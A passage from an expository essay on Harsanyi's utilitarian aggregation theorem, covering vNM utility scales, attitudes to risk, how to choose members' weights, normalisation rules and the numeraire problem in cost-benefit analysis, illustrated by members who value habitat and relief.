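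Harsanyi's coin-flip test for comparing a person's gains doesn't resolve the dispute. By that test, Ana gains more from moving from 0 to 36 than from 36 to 100, because she prefers a sure 36 (a utility of 60) to a coin flip between 0 and 100 (an expected utility of 50). But her score rises by 36 in the first move and by 64 in the second. Sen could say that the test can't separate how much she gains from how much she dislikes risk.

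Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse tried to show that the vNM scale is less arbitrary than Weymark thought. Broome argued that vNM theory describes both a ranking of lotteries and an operation that mixes two lotteries in given proportions.

Measuring utility can be compared to measuring length. If we can only rank rods by length, any numbers in the right order will do. Once we can also lay rods end to end, it's natural to require that the number for two joined rods be the sum of their numbers, which fixes the scale up to a choice of unit. Mixing could do the same for utility. If a half-and-half mixture of two options must get the average of their numbers, only vNM functions qualify.

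Weymark (2005) replied to Broome and Risse in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*. He conceded that they point to a real feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but showed that the objection still applies when mixing is included.

The example of the rods suggests why. We could give each rod the number 2 to the power of its length, and multiply the numbers when we join two rods. These numbers would describe the ranking and the joining just as accurately. Similarly, we could replace Ana's utilities of 1 and 3 with 2 and 8, and give a coin flip between them their geometric mean, √(2 × 8) = 4. This agrees with the old scale, on which the flip was worth 2, because 4 is 2 to the power 2. Convenience is a good enough reason to measure length on an additive scale, but it isn't a moral reason to add one set of numbers when we could multiply another, and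 Weymark finds no compelling moral reason in the appeal to mixing.

Broome had another proposal, but Weymark shows that it needs a relation of strength of preference as well as the expected utility axioms. This relation lets us say that Ana prefers one outcome to another more strongly than she prefers a third to a fourth. We could then adopt an axiom that makes the relation agree with her choices between coin flips. Mongin developed a version of this approach in 2002, but he and Fleurbaey now consider it question-begging, because the axiom comes close to assuming what Harsanyi needed to prove.

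Another defence starts from a theory of well-being that doesn't depend on people's actual preferences. Daskal notes that Weymark himself suggested this in 1991 and that Risse developed a version based on idealised desires, roughly what people would want under better conditions. This version could rule out caution that comes from panic or misjudging the odds. But if Ana would be cautious even under ideal conditions, we would still have to decide whether her caution is part of her well-being or only part of how she approaches gambles.

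### Starting from a utilitarian ranking

Sen wanted a concept of welfare that doesn't depend on vNM theory. Fleurbaey and Mongin try to answer him by assuming such a concept and working out what follows when they apply Harsanyi's premises to it.

1. Each member has a welfare number for every sure outcome, and a classical utilitarian ranks the sure outcomes by the sum of these numbers. Like Bentham, this utilitarian has no view about risk yet.
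2. Each member's vNM function ranks sure outcomes in the same order as the member's welfare. It can otherwise be any increasing function of welfare, such as Ana's square root.
3. It is possible to extend the utilitarian ranking to lotteries so that it satisfies the expected utility axioms and Pareto indifference. They call this Assumption H.
4. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking then has a vNM function that is a weighted sum of the members' vNM functions. Since it also ranks sure outcomes by total welfare, this function is an increasing function *f* of the total. With two members whose welfare is *z*₁ and *z*₂, this means that *f*(*z*₁ + *z*₂) = *b*₁*f*₁(*z*₁) + *b*₂*f*₂(*z*₂), where *f*₁ and *f*₂ turn welfare into vNM utility and the *b*s are the weights.
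5. This equation forces all three functions to be straight lines. Suppose Ben's welfare falls from 10 to 9 and Ana's rises by 1. Total welfare is the same, so the left side doesn't change, and Ana's gain on the right side has to equal Ben's loss. But Ben's loss doesn't depend on where Ana started. So an extra unit of welfare must add the same amount to Ana's utility at every level.
6. Each member's vNM utility is therefore a positive multiple of the member's welfare, plus a constant. Any other group that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions maximises a weighted sum of vNM utilities, so it also maximises a weighted sum of welfare.

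The proof also requires that welfare and utility vary continuously, and that one member's welfare can change without changing the others'. Fleurbaey and Mongin note that if all the goods are public, the second condition requires the members' preferences to be different enough, as Ana's and Ben's are. Adding a third member who cared only about the totals of habitat and relief would normally violate this condition, because three welfare levels can't normally vary freely when only two quantities do. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove a more general version that covers some such groups, but the weights may not be unique, and some may be negative even under strong Pareto.

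They conclude that if a utilitarian can accept Harsanyi's premises, the theorem really is about utilitarianism. They don't claim to have shown that utilitarianism is correct, and the weights they derive may be unequal.

Assumption H is the step to resist, even though it only requires of the utilitarian what Harsanyi already requires of every group. Together with the other assumptions, it implies that nobody is cautious about welfare, and Ana is. Suppose Ben gets 0 whatever happens. Ana prefers a sure 36 to a coin flip between 0 and 100, so the group has to prefer the sure 36 too. Now suppose Ana gets 0 whatever happens. Ben prefers the flip to the sure 36, so the group has to prefer the flip. But the total scores are the same in both cases, so a group that goes by totals can't treat them differently.

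A utilitarian who wants to maximise expected total welfare could satisfy the expected utility axioms, but would have to override Ana when she turns down the flip. Fleurbaey and Mongin see only two ways to escape their conclusion. The first is to call Assumption H irrelevant to utilitarianism, which they don't expect any utilitarian to defend. The second is to reject expected utility or the Pareto condition on its own merits, as Diamond and other critics do. The example with Ana and Ben suggests that a utilitarian could also find both conditions appealing in general, but reject the Pareto condition for gambles because it conflicts with adding up the welfare of cautious people.

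*Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by combining Harsanyi's theorem with a later one by Charles Harvey, which uses how strongly people prefer one outcome to another instead of gambles. If both theorems hold in the same setting, each person's vNM utility must coincide with a utility function based on strength of preference. The paper infers that at least one of Harsanyi's axioms is very strong, since it makes two quite different notions agree. If the two notions shouldn't agree, his axioms may be inadequate. The mathematics is close to Fleurbaey and Mongin's, so the disagreement is about whether it's more plausible that utility and welfare coincide or that one of the premises is false.

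### Whether welfare has an exact scale

Sen's objection assumes that welfare already has a scale of its own, which vNM utility could fail to match. Greaves agrees with the critics that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, since vNM theory doesn't provide comparisons between people. But she thinks there was no exact quantity called "well-being" for vNM utility to misrepresent.

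In one of her examples, a team has to carry cubic packages through doorways of various sizes, and someone asks whether a package that is twice as big needs a doorway that is twice as wide. Everyone agrees on which packages are bigger than others, but the ordinary use of "big" doesn't settle whether "twice as big" means twice the side length, twice the face area or twice the volume. The question has no answer until someone picks one of these meanings.

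Greaves suggests that before decision theory, "well-being" didn't refer to a single precise scale. People agreed well enough on which lives were better, but several scales fitted what they said about how much better, and only some of these matched vNM utility. On this view, Harsanyi picked one that did. Physicists after Einstein could similarly decide that "mass" would mean rest mass (the mass of an object that isn't moving), although Newton's followers had used the word for what turned out to be two different quantities. If "well-being" has the meaning Harsanyi picked and his premises are true, weighted utilitarianism is true as well.

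It would help Sen's case if there were a good rival scale. Greaves considers three that don't start from vNM utility:

- If welfare is happiness, we could count the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states. This works only if there are finitely many levels between any two.
- We could use whatever in the brain determines happiness, such as how often certain neurons fire. It isn't yet known whether there is a suitable quantity.
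- We could treat a life as a bundle of things like health, education and housing, and look for a scale on which their contributions add up. This requires the value of each to be independent of the others, which isn't plausible for these examples.

She adds that the brain-based scales might have little to do with what matters. There could be far more levels of happiness between two very happy states than between two miserable ones, even if both differences mattered equally. The vNM scale at least comes from judgements about which outcomes are worth risking for which others.

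Greaves's conclusion is tentative, because it depends on how words get their meanings. It also conflicts with Fleurbaey and Mongin's approach. If "well-being" has no exact meaning apart from vNM utility, their welfare numbers are mathematics without an interpretation, and calling them welfare doesn't give them one.

A critic could reply that ordinary talk about welfare is more definite than this. Greaves appeals to the platitude that a hundred dollars improves your life more if you are very poor than if you are comfortable, to show that well-being is more than a ranking. It seems just as ordinary to say that someone turned down a good gamble on their own welfare because they were cautious. On Harsanyi's scale, nobody can be cautious in this sense. If Ana takes a sure 36 over the coin flip, then 36 must be more than halfway from 0 to 100 in welfare, whatever she says about it. If the ordinary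 concept allows for such caution, Harsanyi changed its meaning when he chose this scale.

It's hard to tell whether it does. People usually call someone cautious about money or health, and Harsanyi can explain such caution by saying that extra money or health adds less and less to welfare. People rarely discuss gambles on welfare itself, so Greaves may well be right that the word was too vague to prove Harsanyi wrong. But the same vagueness limits what Harsanyi achieved. On another scale that fits ordinary usage equally well, his premises would imply that even weighted utilitarianism is false, as they do for the scores of Ana and Ben.

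Broome defends Harsanyi against the standard objection, but he doubts that we have a clear intuitive idea of how much better one thing is than another. Greaves quotes the passage, which is from his *Can There Be a Preference-Based Utilitarianism?* (2008). She thinks that where we lack such an idea, the right response is to choose a scale and say that we have chosen it. Her main criticism of Harsanyi is that he didn't say he was choosing one.

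### When the utilities express values

Ana's and Ben's original functions, 4*h* + *r* and *h* + 4*r*, express values rather than welfare, so a delegate doesn't need to show that vNM utility measures how well off Ana and Ben are. The delegate can also ignore Weymark's relabelling, because it doesn't change any choice or exchange rate.

But the problem with the marsh and the hedgerows remains. If the scores measure how good Ana and Ben think each project is, Ana's caution still determines which of two sure projects the group prefers. It can also change the group's exchange rate between sure gains. Suppose the community has 20 units of habitat and 20 units of relief, so that 4*h* + *r* is 100. If Ana's vNM function is 10√(4*h* + *r*), her own exchange rate is still 4, but near this point each gain adds half as much to her utility as it would under 4*h* + *r*. With equal weights, a little more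 habitat adds 2 + 1 = 3 per unit to the group's utility, and a little more relief adds 0.5 + 4 = 4.5. The group's exchange rate for habitat is therefore 0.67, instead of the 1 it would be without her caution.

Whether this is reasonable depends on why Ana is cautious. She may think that the first gains matter most, for instance because saving the last marsh in the region is more important than adding a tenth. In that case her vNM function is a better guide to her values than her score. It makes sense for her to have less influence on a further unit of habitat when the community already has plenty, because she herself thinks that unit matters less.

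She may instead think that every point matters equally, but that it's wrong to gamble with habitat that other creatures depend on. Her caution is then a view about how to decide, and it's odd for that view to reduce her influence over a deal that involves no gamble. Ana makes the same choices between lotteries whichever reason she has, so the delegate can't infer the reason from her choices. It could ask her, but she may have no definite answer, just as Greaves suspects there is none about well-being.

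Even if caution is only a view about how to decide, a delegate can't simply ignore it in sure choices and respect it in risky ones. Such a delegate would prefer the marsh to the hedgerows because the marsh has the higher total score. It would be indifferent between the hedgerows and the lottery over the marsh, the shelter and both, because Ana and Ben are. And it would prefer the lottery to the marsh, because the lottery offers a 90% chance of something as good and a 10% chance of something better. It could therefore pay to trade the hedgerows for the marsh, pay again to trade the marsh for the lottery, and then swap the lottery for the hedgerows it started with. For a delegate that faces both sure and risky offers, respecting caution in both seems the better option.

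The members could also agree on one attitude to risk for the whole group. Dietrich (2025), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, proposes something similar for welfare. He treats vNM utility as a mixture of a person's welfare and their attitude to risks in welfare, and suggests society should adopt people's average attitude. If Ana and Ben's group did this and ranked sure projects by total score, it would sometimes have to override one of them on a gamble that the other didn't care about. Ana and Ben might accept this in advance to keep attitudes to risk out of sure trades, but the delegate would need their permission.

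The effect of caution on small deals also depends on how the group matches its members' scales. The group got its rate of 0.67 by giving Ana's cautious function the same values at 0 and 100 as her score. But near a score of 100 she is hardly cautious, and would give up only about 0.02 points to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 3 points. If the group instead matched the two functions so that a small gain from the present position counted the same under both, Ana's weight would double and the rate would return to 1.

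## The weights

Harsanyi's theorem starts from a group that already has preferences and guarantees that some weights fit them. It doesn't determine how the group should match its members' scales. Any list of positive weights fits some group that satisfies every premise, even weights so unequal that the group sides with Ana in almost every dispute. Ana and Ben can't use the theorem to choose weights when they appoint a delegate, because their group has no preferences yet.

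### Equal on which scale?

The obvious choice is to weight everyone equally, but this isn't yet a definite rule. Suppose the group's function is

3(4*h* + *r*) + (*h* + 4*r*) = 13*h* + 7*r*.

Ana's weight is three times Ben's when we represent her preferences by 4*h* + *r*. But 12*h* + 3*r* represents them just as well, and if we use it, both weights are 1 and the group's function is still 13*h* + 7*r*. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, we can always build the weights into the members' scales. Any group with positive weights therefore has equal weights on some choice of scales. "Equal weights" describes one particular group only after we have chosen a normalisation, a convention that fixes the scale of each member's function so that the functions can be added.

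Mongin rejects two shortcuts to equal weights. One is to require that swapping the members' utilities not change the group's formula. But the original theorem covers only one profile of preferences at a time, so the group could use a different formula if Ana and Ben swapped preferences, and any symmetry in the formula would be due to chance.

The other shortcut is to rescale the members' functions until every weight is 1. Mongin replies that this needs the axiom that the group's preferences don't depend on how we rescale each function separately. The original theorem doesn't include this axiom, and adding it to his multi-profile version leads to dictatorship.

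### A third member

Even after we fix everyone's scale, we may not be able to work out the weights from the group's preferences. Suppose Cleo joins the community and her function is *h* + *r*. The group's function is also *h* + *r*.

The group may be following Cleo and ignoring Ana and Ben, or ignoring Cleo and weighting Ana and Ben equally. Ana's and Ben's utilities add up to (4*h* + *r*) + (*h* + 4*r*) = 5(*h* + *r*), which ranks every lottery as *h* + *r* does. Weights of 0.1 for Ana, 0.1 for Ben and 0.5 for Cleo also work. In general, Ana and Ben can each have any weight *w* if Cleo has 1 − 5*w*. If *w* is 0.4, Cleo's weight is −1, although the group's preferences are the same as hers. Fleurbaey and Mongin give a similar example, in which the third member's utility is the sum of the other two's.

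The weights are unique only if the members have independent prospects, meaning that each cares about some trade that leaves all the others indifferent. Cleo's arrival breaks this condition. The group's response to giving up 1 unit of relief for 4 units of habitat used to reveal Ana's weight, but Cleo gains 3 from that trade, so the response now depends on both Ana's weight and Cleo's. No trade matters only to Cleo, because Ana is indifferent only when the group gives up 4 units of relief for each unit of habitat, and Ben only when it gives up a quarter of a unit.

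Baucells and Samet (2018), in *Coalition preferences with individual prospects*, prove that this condition holds exactly when the members' utility functions are linearly independent, meaning that no member's function is a weighted sum of the others'. Linear independence requires the space of possible utility functions to have at least as many dimensions as the group has members. If utilities are linear, each value adds only one dimension, so the weights can't be unique in a group with more members than values, such as three people who care about two values.

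Differences in caution can help us identify the weights. If Cleo's function is √(*h* + *r*), we can offer the group a choice between one unit of both goods for sure and a coin flip between two units of both and nothing. Ana and Ben each expect a utility of 5 either way, but Cleo gets about 1.41 from the sure option and expects only 1 from the flip. We can then tell from the group's choice whether she has any weight. But this evidence is fragile because it depends entirely on measuring the members' attitudes to risk correctly.

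Which weights are the real ones matters in practice only if someone's preferences change. Suppose Cleo comes to care twice as much about habitat as about relief. The delegate's exchange rate should change if it has been following her, but not if it has been weighting Ana and Ben equally and ignoring her. Someone who audited every choice the delegate had made couldn't tell whether it had been representing Cleo, and so couldn't tell whether the rate should change.

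### What the weights could express

#### Comparisons of welfare

The weights may convert everyone's utility into a common unit of welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show how impartiality would then make the weights equal. They take impartiality to mean that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Suppose Ana is at level 1 and Ben is at level 2, and they trade places. The group's total must stay the same, so moving from level 1 to level 2 must add as much to Ana's weighted utility as it would to Ben's. This holds for any two levels, so their weighted utility functions can differ only by a constant.

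It also follows that Ana and Ben have the same attitude to risks in their own well-being, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk find incredible. If Ana is cautious and Ben isn't, as in the example of the marsh and the hedgerows, the group can't satisfy both this principle and Harsanyi's premises.

It's also unclear how to make the comparisons. Harsanyi appealed to what philosophers now call extended preferences, such as a preference for being Ana in one situation over being Ben in another. *Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) shows that this approach faces a problem related to Arrow's impossibility theorem. *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2018) argues that, depending on the details, the approach conflicts with the ordinary view that well-being is the satisfaction of preferences, yields too few comparisons, or has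 other odd implications.

A more basic objection in Ana and Ben's case is that their functions express values, so even a perfect measure of welfare wouldn't show how much of Ben's concern for animals should count as equal to a given amount of Ana's concern for habitat.

#### An ethical judgement

On Broome's view, when we judge that a benefit to Ana counts for more than a benefit to Ben, we are already judging that it is the greater benefit. We don't have to measure the benefits first, because our ethical judgements about outcomes help determine the measure. Jeffrey held a similar view. In a passage that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk quote, he said that we can derive comparisons between people from a social ranking we judge to be fair.

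This makes it hard to say that a group undervalues someone. If the group sacrifices something Ben cares about deeply for something minor that Ana wants, it can reply that Ben's loss must have been smaller than Ana's gain. Broome could answer that only correct judgements determine how the loss and gain compare. But the group wanted the weights to help it tell which judgements are correct, so it would now need another way to do that. With Cleo in the group, even a complete and correct ranking of outcomes wouldn't determine how her gains compare with Ana's.

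Philosophers also disagree about whether Harsanyi's premises already contain comparisons between people. Broome thinks they do, because a group with complete preferences must be able to rank outcomes in which one person gains and another loses. Mongin agrees that the premises contain such comparisons, but doubts that completeness is their only source. A group that consistently ranked only some of these outcomes would already be making comparisons.

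Nebel defends Harsanyi's view that the theorem doesn't need interpersonal comparisons in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022). He treats the weights as constants with units, not pure numbers. For example, a courier might charge $2 per metre of length and $3 per kilogram. We can't add metres to kilograms, but we can add the two charges because both are in dollars. Similarly, Ana's weight converts her utility into the group's utility, and Ben's weight does the same for his.

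This seems to be the best way to understand the theorem, and it shows how little we can learn about the weights from the theorem. The courier has to choose its prices and can't do so by working out whether a metre is bigger than a kilogram.

#### Bargaining strength

The weights could instead reflect what each member would get by negotiating. This would help explain why members accept them, since a member who could do better elsewhere might otherwise leave. But Ben's bargaining position may be weak only because he would lose the most if the group broke up, and that is no reason to give less weight to what he values.

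Standard theories of bargaining don't produce fixed weights. Nash's solution maximises the product of the members' gains over having no deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each of two members the same fraction of the most they could gain. Peitler and Schlag prove that neither solution always picks the best option for a group that satisfies the expected utility axioms. If Ana and Ben have to choose between the wetland and the sanctuary, both solutions select a coin flip between the projects rather than either one outright, as Diamond would. The members could still bargain over the weights once and then keep them.

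#### A constitution

Finally, Ana, Ben and Cleo could write the weights into the group's founding rules, as a company's articles set the number of votes per share. They could do this without agreeing on a theory of welfare. The rules could also state that Cleo has a weight, even if the group's choices could never reveal it.

A rule such as "one member, one weight" doesn't settle the trade-offs until the constitution also fixes the scales on which members' utilities are measured. Members who know their own preferences will favour whichever scales help them, so their disagreement about habitat and relief may become a disagreement about scales. If they all agree, the constitution gives the delegate authority to use the weights, but it doesn't show that a different set would have been worse.

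### Agreement between subgroups

Some economists have looked for further axioms to narrow down the weights. One is the extended Pareto condition, which Baucells and Samet trace to Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik in 1974. Whenever two subgroups with no members in common both find one lottery at least as good as another, the combined group must too. If one of the subgroups also strictly prefers it, the combined group must strictly prefer it as well.

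Suppose for now that Cleo also cares about clean water, so that the three members' functions are linearly independent. When they decide in pairs, Ana and Ben give Ben twice Ana's weight, and Ben and Cleo give Cleo three times Ben's.

- The whole group consists of the pair Ana and Ben, plus Cleo. By the theorem, its function is a weighted sum of the pair's function and Cleo's, so Ben has twice Ana's weight in the whole group too.
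- The whole group also consists of Ana, plus the pair Ben and Cleo. By the same reasoning, Cleo has three times Ben's weight.
- The weights of Ana, Ben and Cleo are therefore in the ratio 1 : 2 : 6, and Ana and Cleo must use the ratio 1 : 6 when they decide as a pair.

In *Multiperson utility*, Baucells and Shapley (2008) call this a "no arbitrage" condition. Exchange rates work in much the same way. If a pound buys 2 euros and a euro buys 3 shekels, a pound has to buy 6 shekels, or traders could make money by exchanging the currencies in a circle. Under some further conditions, *n* − 1 pairs are enough to fix the weights of all *n* members, as long as the pairs link everyone.

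Baucells and Samet extend this to larger subgroups that overlap. In their example, seven people sit on four committees: 1, 2 and 3; 2, 3 and 4; 3, 5 and 6; and 4 and 7. If each committee can rank every pair of lotteries, so can the whole group, and a single set of weights fits the group and all the committees. Anyone who sits on two committees provides a common unit for the two committees' scales.

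This doesn't work if the members care only about habitat and relief. Suppose we rescale their functions so that the coefficients add up to 1, and the subgroups have the following preferences.

| Subgroup | Utility function | Ratio of weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana and Cleo | 0.65*h* + 0.35*r* | 1 : 1 |
| Ben and Cleo | 0.35*h* + 0.65*r* | 1 : 1 |
| Ana and Ben | 0.425*h* + 0.575*r* | 3 : 5 |
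| All three | 0.4625*h* + 0.5375*r* | Not unique |

Ana and Ben each have the same weight as Cleo, so they should have the same weight as each other, but as a pair they use weights in the ratio 3 : 5. These preferences still satisfy the extended Pareto condition. For every split of the three members into two subgroups, the habitat coefficient for all three lies between the coefficients of the two subgroups. For example, 0.4625 lies between Cleo's 0.5 and the 0.425 of Ana and Ben as a pair.

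This is a version of a counterexample by Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021). They prove that the condition does give consistent weights, unique up to a common multiple, if the rescaled functions don't all lie on one line. The rescaled functions always lie on one line when the utilities are linear and there are only two values.

Even when the condition works, it only makes the weights consistent with each other and doesn't determine what Ana and Ben's ratio should be. *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon, 1995) goes further by considering a rule that covers every possible list of preferences. Under the extended Pareto condition, each member's weight then depends only on that member's own preferences.

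Dhillon adds anonymity (exchanging the members' preferences doesn't change the group's) and a weak version of Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. Each member's weight must then be 1 divided by the difference between their highest and lowest utilities. In other words, the group scales each member's utility to run from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best, then adds the utilities up. But the result requires at least three linearly independent utility functions, so it doesn't cover linear preferences over two values either.

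### Everyone's scale from 0 to 1

Peitler and Schlag reach the same kind of scale without the extended Pareto condition, and their result does cover groups that care about only two values. They distinguish the options the group can actually choose, which they call the menu, from all the options that are conceivable. They start with five axioms:

1. The group satisfies the expected utility axioms.
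2. It satisfies strong Pareto.
3. It satisfies anonymity.
4. Its ranking of the menu doesn't depend on anyone's preferences about options outside the menu.
5. Removing an option from the menu doesn't change how the group ranks the rest.

No rule satisfies all five axioms, so Peitler and Schlag weaken either the fourth or the fifth. They call an option comparable to a set of other options if each member finds it exactly as good as some lottery over that set, though the lottery may differ between members. The weakened fifth axiom applies only when the removed options are comparable to the ones that remain. The only rule that then satisfies the axioms adds up the members' utilities, with each member's scaled from 0 for their worst option on the menu to 1 for their best. If they weaken the fourth axiom in a similar way instead, the scale runs from each member's worst conceivable option to their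 best. Both results assume at least 2*n* + 4 conceivable options.

The weights are equal under the menu rule, which we can see by adding a special option for each member that is best for that member and worst for everyone else. Peitler and Schlag show that the axioms make the group indifferent between these options. On the 0-to-1 scale, Ana's special option scores 1 for her and 0 for everyone else, so its value to the group is her weight. Ben's is worth his weight for the same reason, and since the group is indifferent between the two options, the weights must be equal. The special options are comparable to the rest of the menu, so adding or removing them doesn't change how the group ranks the other options.

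#### When the menu changes

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo again have the function *h* + *r* and can choose between a wetland (1 unit of habitat) and a sanctuary (2 units of relief). An outsider then offers them 2 units of habitat in exchange for 5 units of relief.

| Option | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Cleo's utility | Total on the 0-to-1 scale without the offer | Total with the offer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
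| Wetland | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.53 |
| Sanctuary | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Outsider's offer | 3 | −18 | −3 | – | 0.5 |

Without the offer, the group prefers the sanctuary by two votes to one. With only two options, everyone gives 1 to their favourite and 0 to the other, so the rule always follows the majority. With the offer, the group prefers the wetland, so an outsider who wanted a wetland could get one by making an offer that nobody would accept. The offer is so bad for Ben and Cleo that it stretches their scales, and the difference between the wetland and the sanctuary takes up less of each scale. Ben's weight on his original function falls from 1/7 to 1/26 and Cleo's falls from 1 to 1/5, while Ana's stays at 1/2.

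Using all conceivable options avoids this problem. It also gives a better result in an example that Peitler and Schlag take from Pearce. Four children prefer *x*, which gives them 1,001 toys each, to *y*, which gives them 1,000. A fifth child will die under *x* and be cured under *y*. If only these two options count, *x* wins by 4 to 1. But suppose we also count four conceivable options in which one of the other children dies instead. On the new scale, losing one toy makes almost no difference to any of the four, so *y* wins with a total of almost 5, against 4 for *x*.

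But someone now has to decide which options are conceivable. The amount of habitat has no maximum unless the group sets one, and that limit affects everyone's weight. Peitler and Schlag suggest using the menu for bargaining and all conceivable options for public policy. They warn that a planner who could adjust the context to suit each case could justify almost any choice.

#### When some members have more at stake

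Peitler and Schlag also apply their second rule to a firm that sells to students and adults. If it can charge them different prices, students pay $20 and adults pay $35. If it can't, everyone pays $30. Economists usually compare such policies by consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay. Consumer surplus totals $71,250 with separate prices and $82,500 with a single price, so the single price is better by this measure.

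On the 0-to-1 scale, 1 is the surplus a group would get if the product were free. With separate prices, students and adults are both at 0.25. A single price lowers students to about 0.06 and raises adults to about 0.33, so if there are as many students as adults, separate prices are better. In effect, the rule gives a dollar of the students' surplus about six times the weight of a dollar of the adults'.

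This may be fair if the students' surplus is small because they have little money, but it's harder to defend if they just don't care much about the product. The 0-to-1 scale treats these cases alike, because it counts the difference between the best and worst options equally for everyone. Someone whose options range from terrible to wonderful gets no more influence than someone whose options range from bad to quite bad. Anonymity doesn't justify this, because it only requires the group to treat people alike if they have the same preferences over lotteries.

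Another normalisation scales utilities so that one more unit of a chosen good, the numeraire, adds the same amount to everyone's utility, as consumer surplus does with money. Peitler and Schlag show that the group's ranking can then depend on which good we choose.

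## The group's exchange rate as a weighted average

Once a group has settled its members' scales and weights, its exchange rate is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose member *i* gets *a*ᵢ units of utility from a unit of habitat and *b*ᵢ from a unit of relief. The member's function is then *a*ᵢ*h* + *b*ᵢ*r*, and the member's exchange rate for habitat, *R*ᵢ, is *a*ᵢ/*b*ᵢ. To find the group's rate *R*, we divide what a unit of habitat adds to the group's utility by what a unit of relief adds:

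*R* = (*w*₁*a*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ) / (*w*₁*b*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*b*ₙ).

Since *a*ᵢ is the same as *b*ᵢ*R*ᵢ, we can also write this as

*R* = *s*₁*R*₁ + … + *s*ₙ*R*ₙ, where *s*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (*w*₁*b*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*b*ₙ).

The numbers *s*₁ to *s*ₙ add up to 1, so the group's rate is a weighted average of its members' rates. Each member's weight in this average is proportional to their weight in the theorem times the utility they get from one unit of the numeraire, not to their weight in the theorem alone.

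Ana's utility function is 4*h* + *r*, Ben's is *h* + 4*r*, and the group gives each a weight of 1. A unit of relief adds 1 to Ana's utility and 4 to Ben's. In the average, Ana's rate of 4 therefore gets a weight of 0.2 and Ben's rate of 0.25 gets 0.8, so the group's rate is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1. Ben's rate counts for more because giving up a unit of relief lowers his utility four times as much as it lowers Ana's.

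If habitat is the numeraire instead, the averaging weights swap. A unit of habitat adds 4 to Ana's utility and 1 to Ben's, so Ana's weight is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.2. The group's rate for relief is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 1, the same as in the first calculation. The two calculations always agree because both come from the same group function, 5*h* + 5*r*.

### What a plain mean assumes

The plain mean of the members' rates, which ignores their utilities, gives a different group rate depending on which value is the numeraire. With relief as the numeraire, Ana's and Ben's rates for habitat are 4 and 0.25. The mean is (4 + 0.25)/2 = 2.125, so a unit of habitat is worth 2.125 units of relief. With habitat as the numeraire, their rates for relief are 0.25 and 4. The mean is again 2.125, but now a unit of relief is worth 2.125 units of habitat, so a unit of habitat is worth about 0.47 units of relief.

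A delegate that used both average rates would give up 2 units of relief for 1 of habitat, then 2 units of habitat for 1 of relief. The community would end up with one unit less of each, which Ana and Ben both consider a loss.

The delegate can avoid this by always using the same numeraire, but the choice of numeraire determines the rate. A plain mean gives every member the same averaging weight, so it assumes that one more unit of the numeraire adds the same amount to the group's utility through each member. With relief as the numeraire, Ana's weight in the theorem must be four times Ben's, and the group's function is 4(4*h* + *r*) + (*h* + 4*r*) = 17*h* + 8*r*. With habitat as the numeraire, Ben's weight must be four times Ana's, and the function is 8*h* + 17*r*.

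Both functions satisfy all the theorem's conditions. Taking a plain mean is mathematically valid, but anyone who does so has chosen weights for Ana and Ben, possibly without noticing.

In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) allow the numeraire to be any suitable change that everyone considers an improvement, not just a single good. They call people's utilities comparable if some change, the common unit, adds exactly 1 to everyone's utility wherever they start. We put Ana's and Ben's functions into a common unit by dividing each function by the amount the unit adds to it, so each member's weight is 1 divided by that amount.

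| Common unit | Ana's weight | Ben's weight | Group's exchange rate for habitat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 unit of relief | 1 | 1/4 | 2.125 |
| 1 unit of relief and 1 of habitat | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1 |
| 1 unit of habitat | 1/4 | 1 | 0.47 |

The unit can even include a loss. Ana and Ben would both welcome gaining 1 unit of relief and losing 0.2 units of habitat, and with this trade as the unit, the group's rate is about 3.35. With a suitable unit, we can get any rate between Ben's 1/4 and Ana's 4. Caradonna and Raines trace the freedom in Harsanyi's weights to the choice of unit, since many units usually qualify.

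A common unit restricts the scales of the members' utility functions once there are more members than values. If Ana and Ben keep their original functions, the unit has to add the same amount to both, so it must contain equal amounts of habitat and relief. One unit of each adds 5 to Ana's utility and to Ben's, but only 2 to Cleo's if her function is *h* + *r*, so her function has to be rescaled to 2.5*h* + 2.5*r*. Cleo's weight couldn't be inferred from the group's choices, but a common unit would determine it.

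### The numeraire in cost-benefit analysis

Economists meet the same problem in cost-benefit analysis, which usually adds up what people would pay for a project and compares the total with its cost. Brekke (1993), in *Do Cost-Benefit Analyses favour Environmentalists?*, gives an example with a materialist and an environmentalist who share the same environment. The materialist's utility is 100 times their own money plus environmental quality. The environmentalist's utility is their own money plus 100 times environmental quality. A project raises environmental quality by 1 unit and costs each of them 1 unit of money.

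| | Materialist | Environmentalist | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Net benefit in money | −0.99 | +99 | +49 |
| Net benefit in environmental units | −99 | +0.99 | −49 |

If we measure the project in money, it would pass even if only 1% of people were environmentalists, but if we measure it in environmental units, it would fail even if 99% were. If we instead add the utilities as written, the materialist loses 99 and the environmentalist gains 99, so the group is indifferent.

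More generally, a plain mean gives more influence to people who place little value on the numeraire, because they would give up more of it for the things they care about. Ana's rate is 4 partly because she values habitat highly and partly because she doesn't mind giving up relief.

The difference can be large in practice. Brekke used a survey in which 1,852 people said how much they would pay to halve air pollution from cars, and the average was 685 kroner. When he assumed that the cleaner air, rather than a krone, was worth the same to everyone, the project was worth doing only if it cost each person no more than 31 kroner. To get this figure, he had to treat the 277 people who said they would pay nothing as if they would pay a small amount, because a single zero would have reduced the figure to zero.

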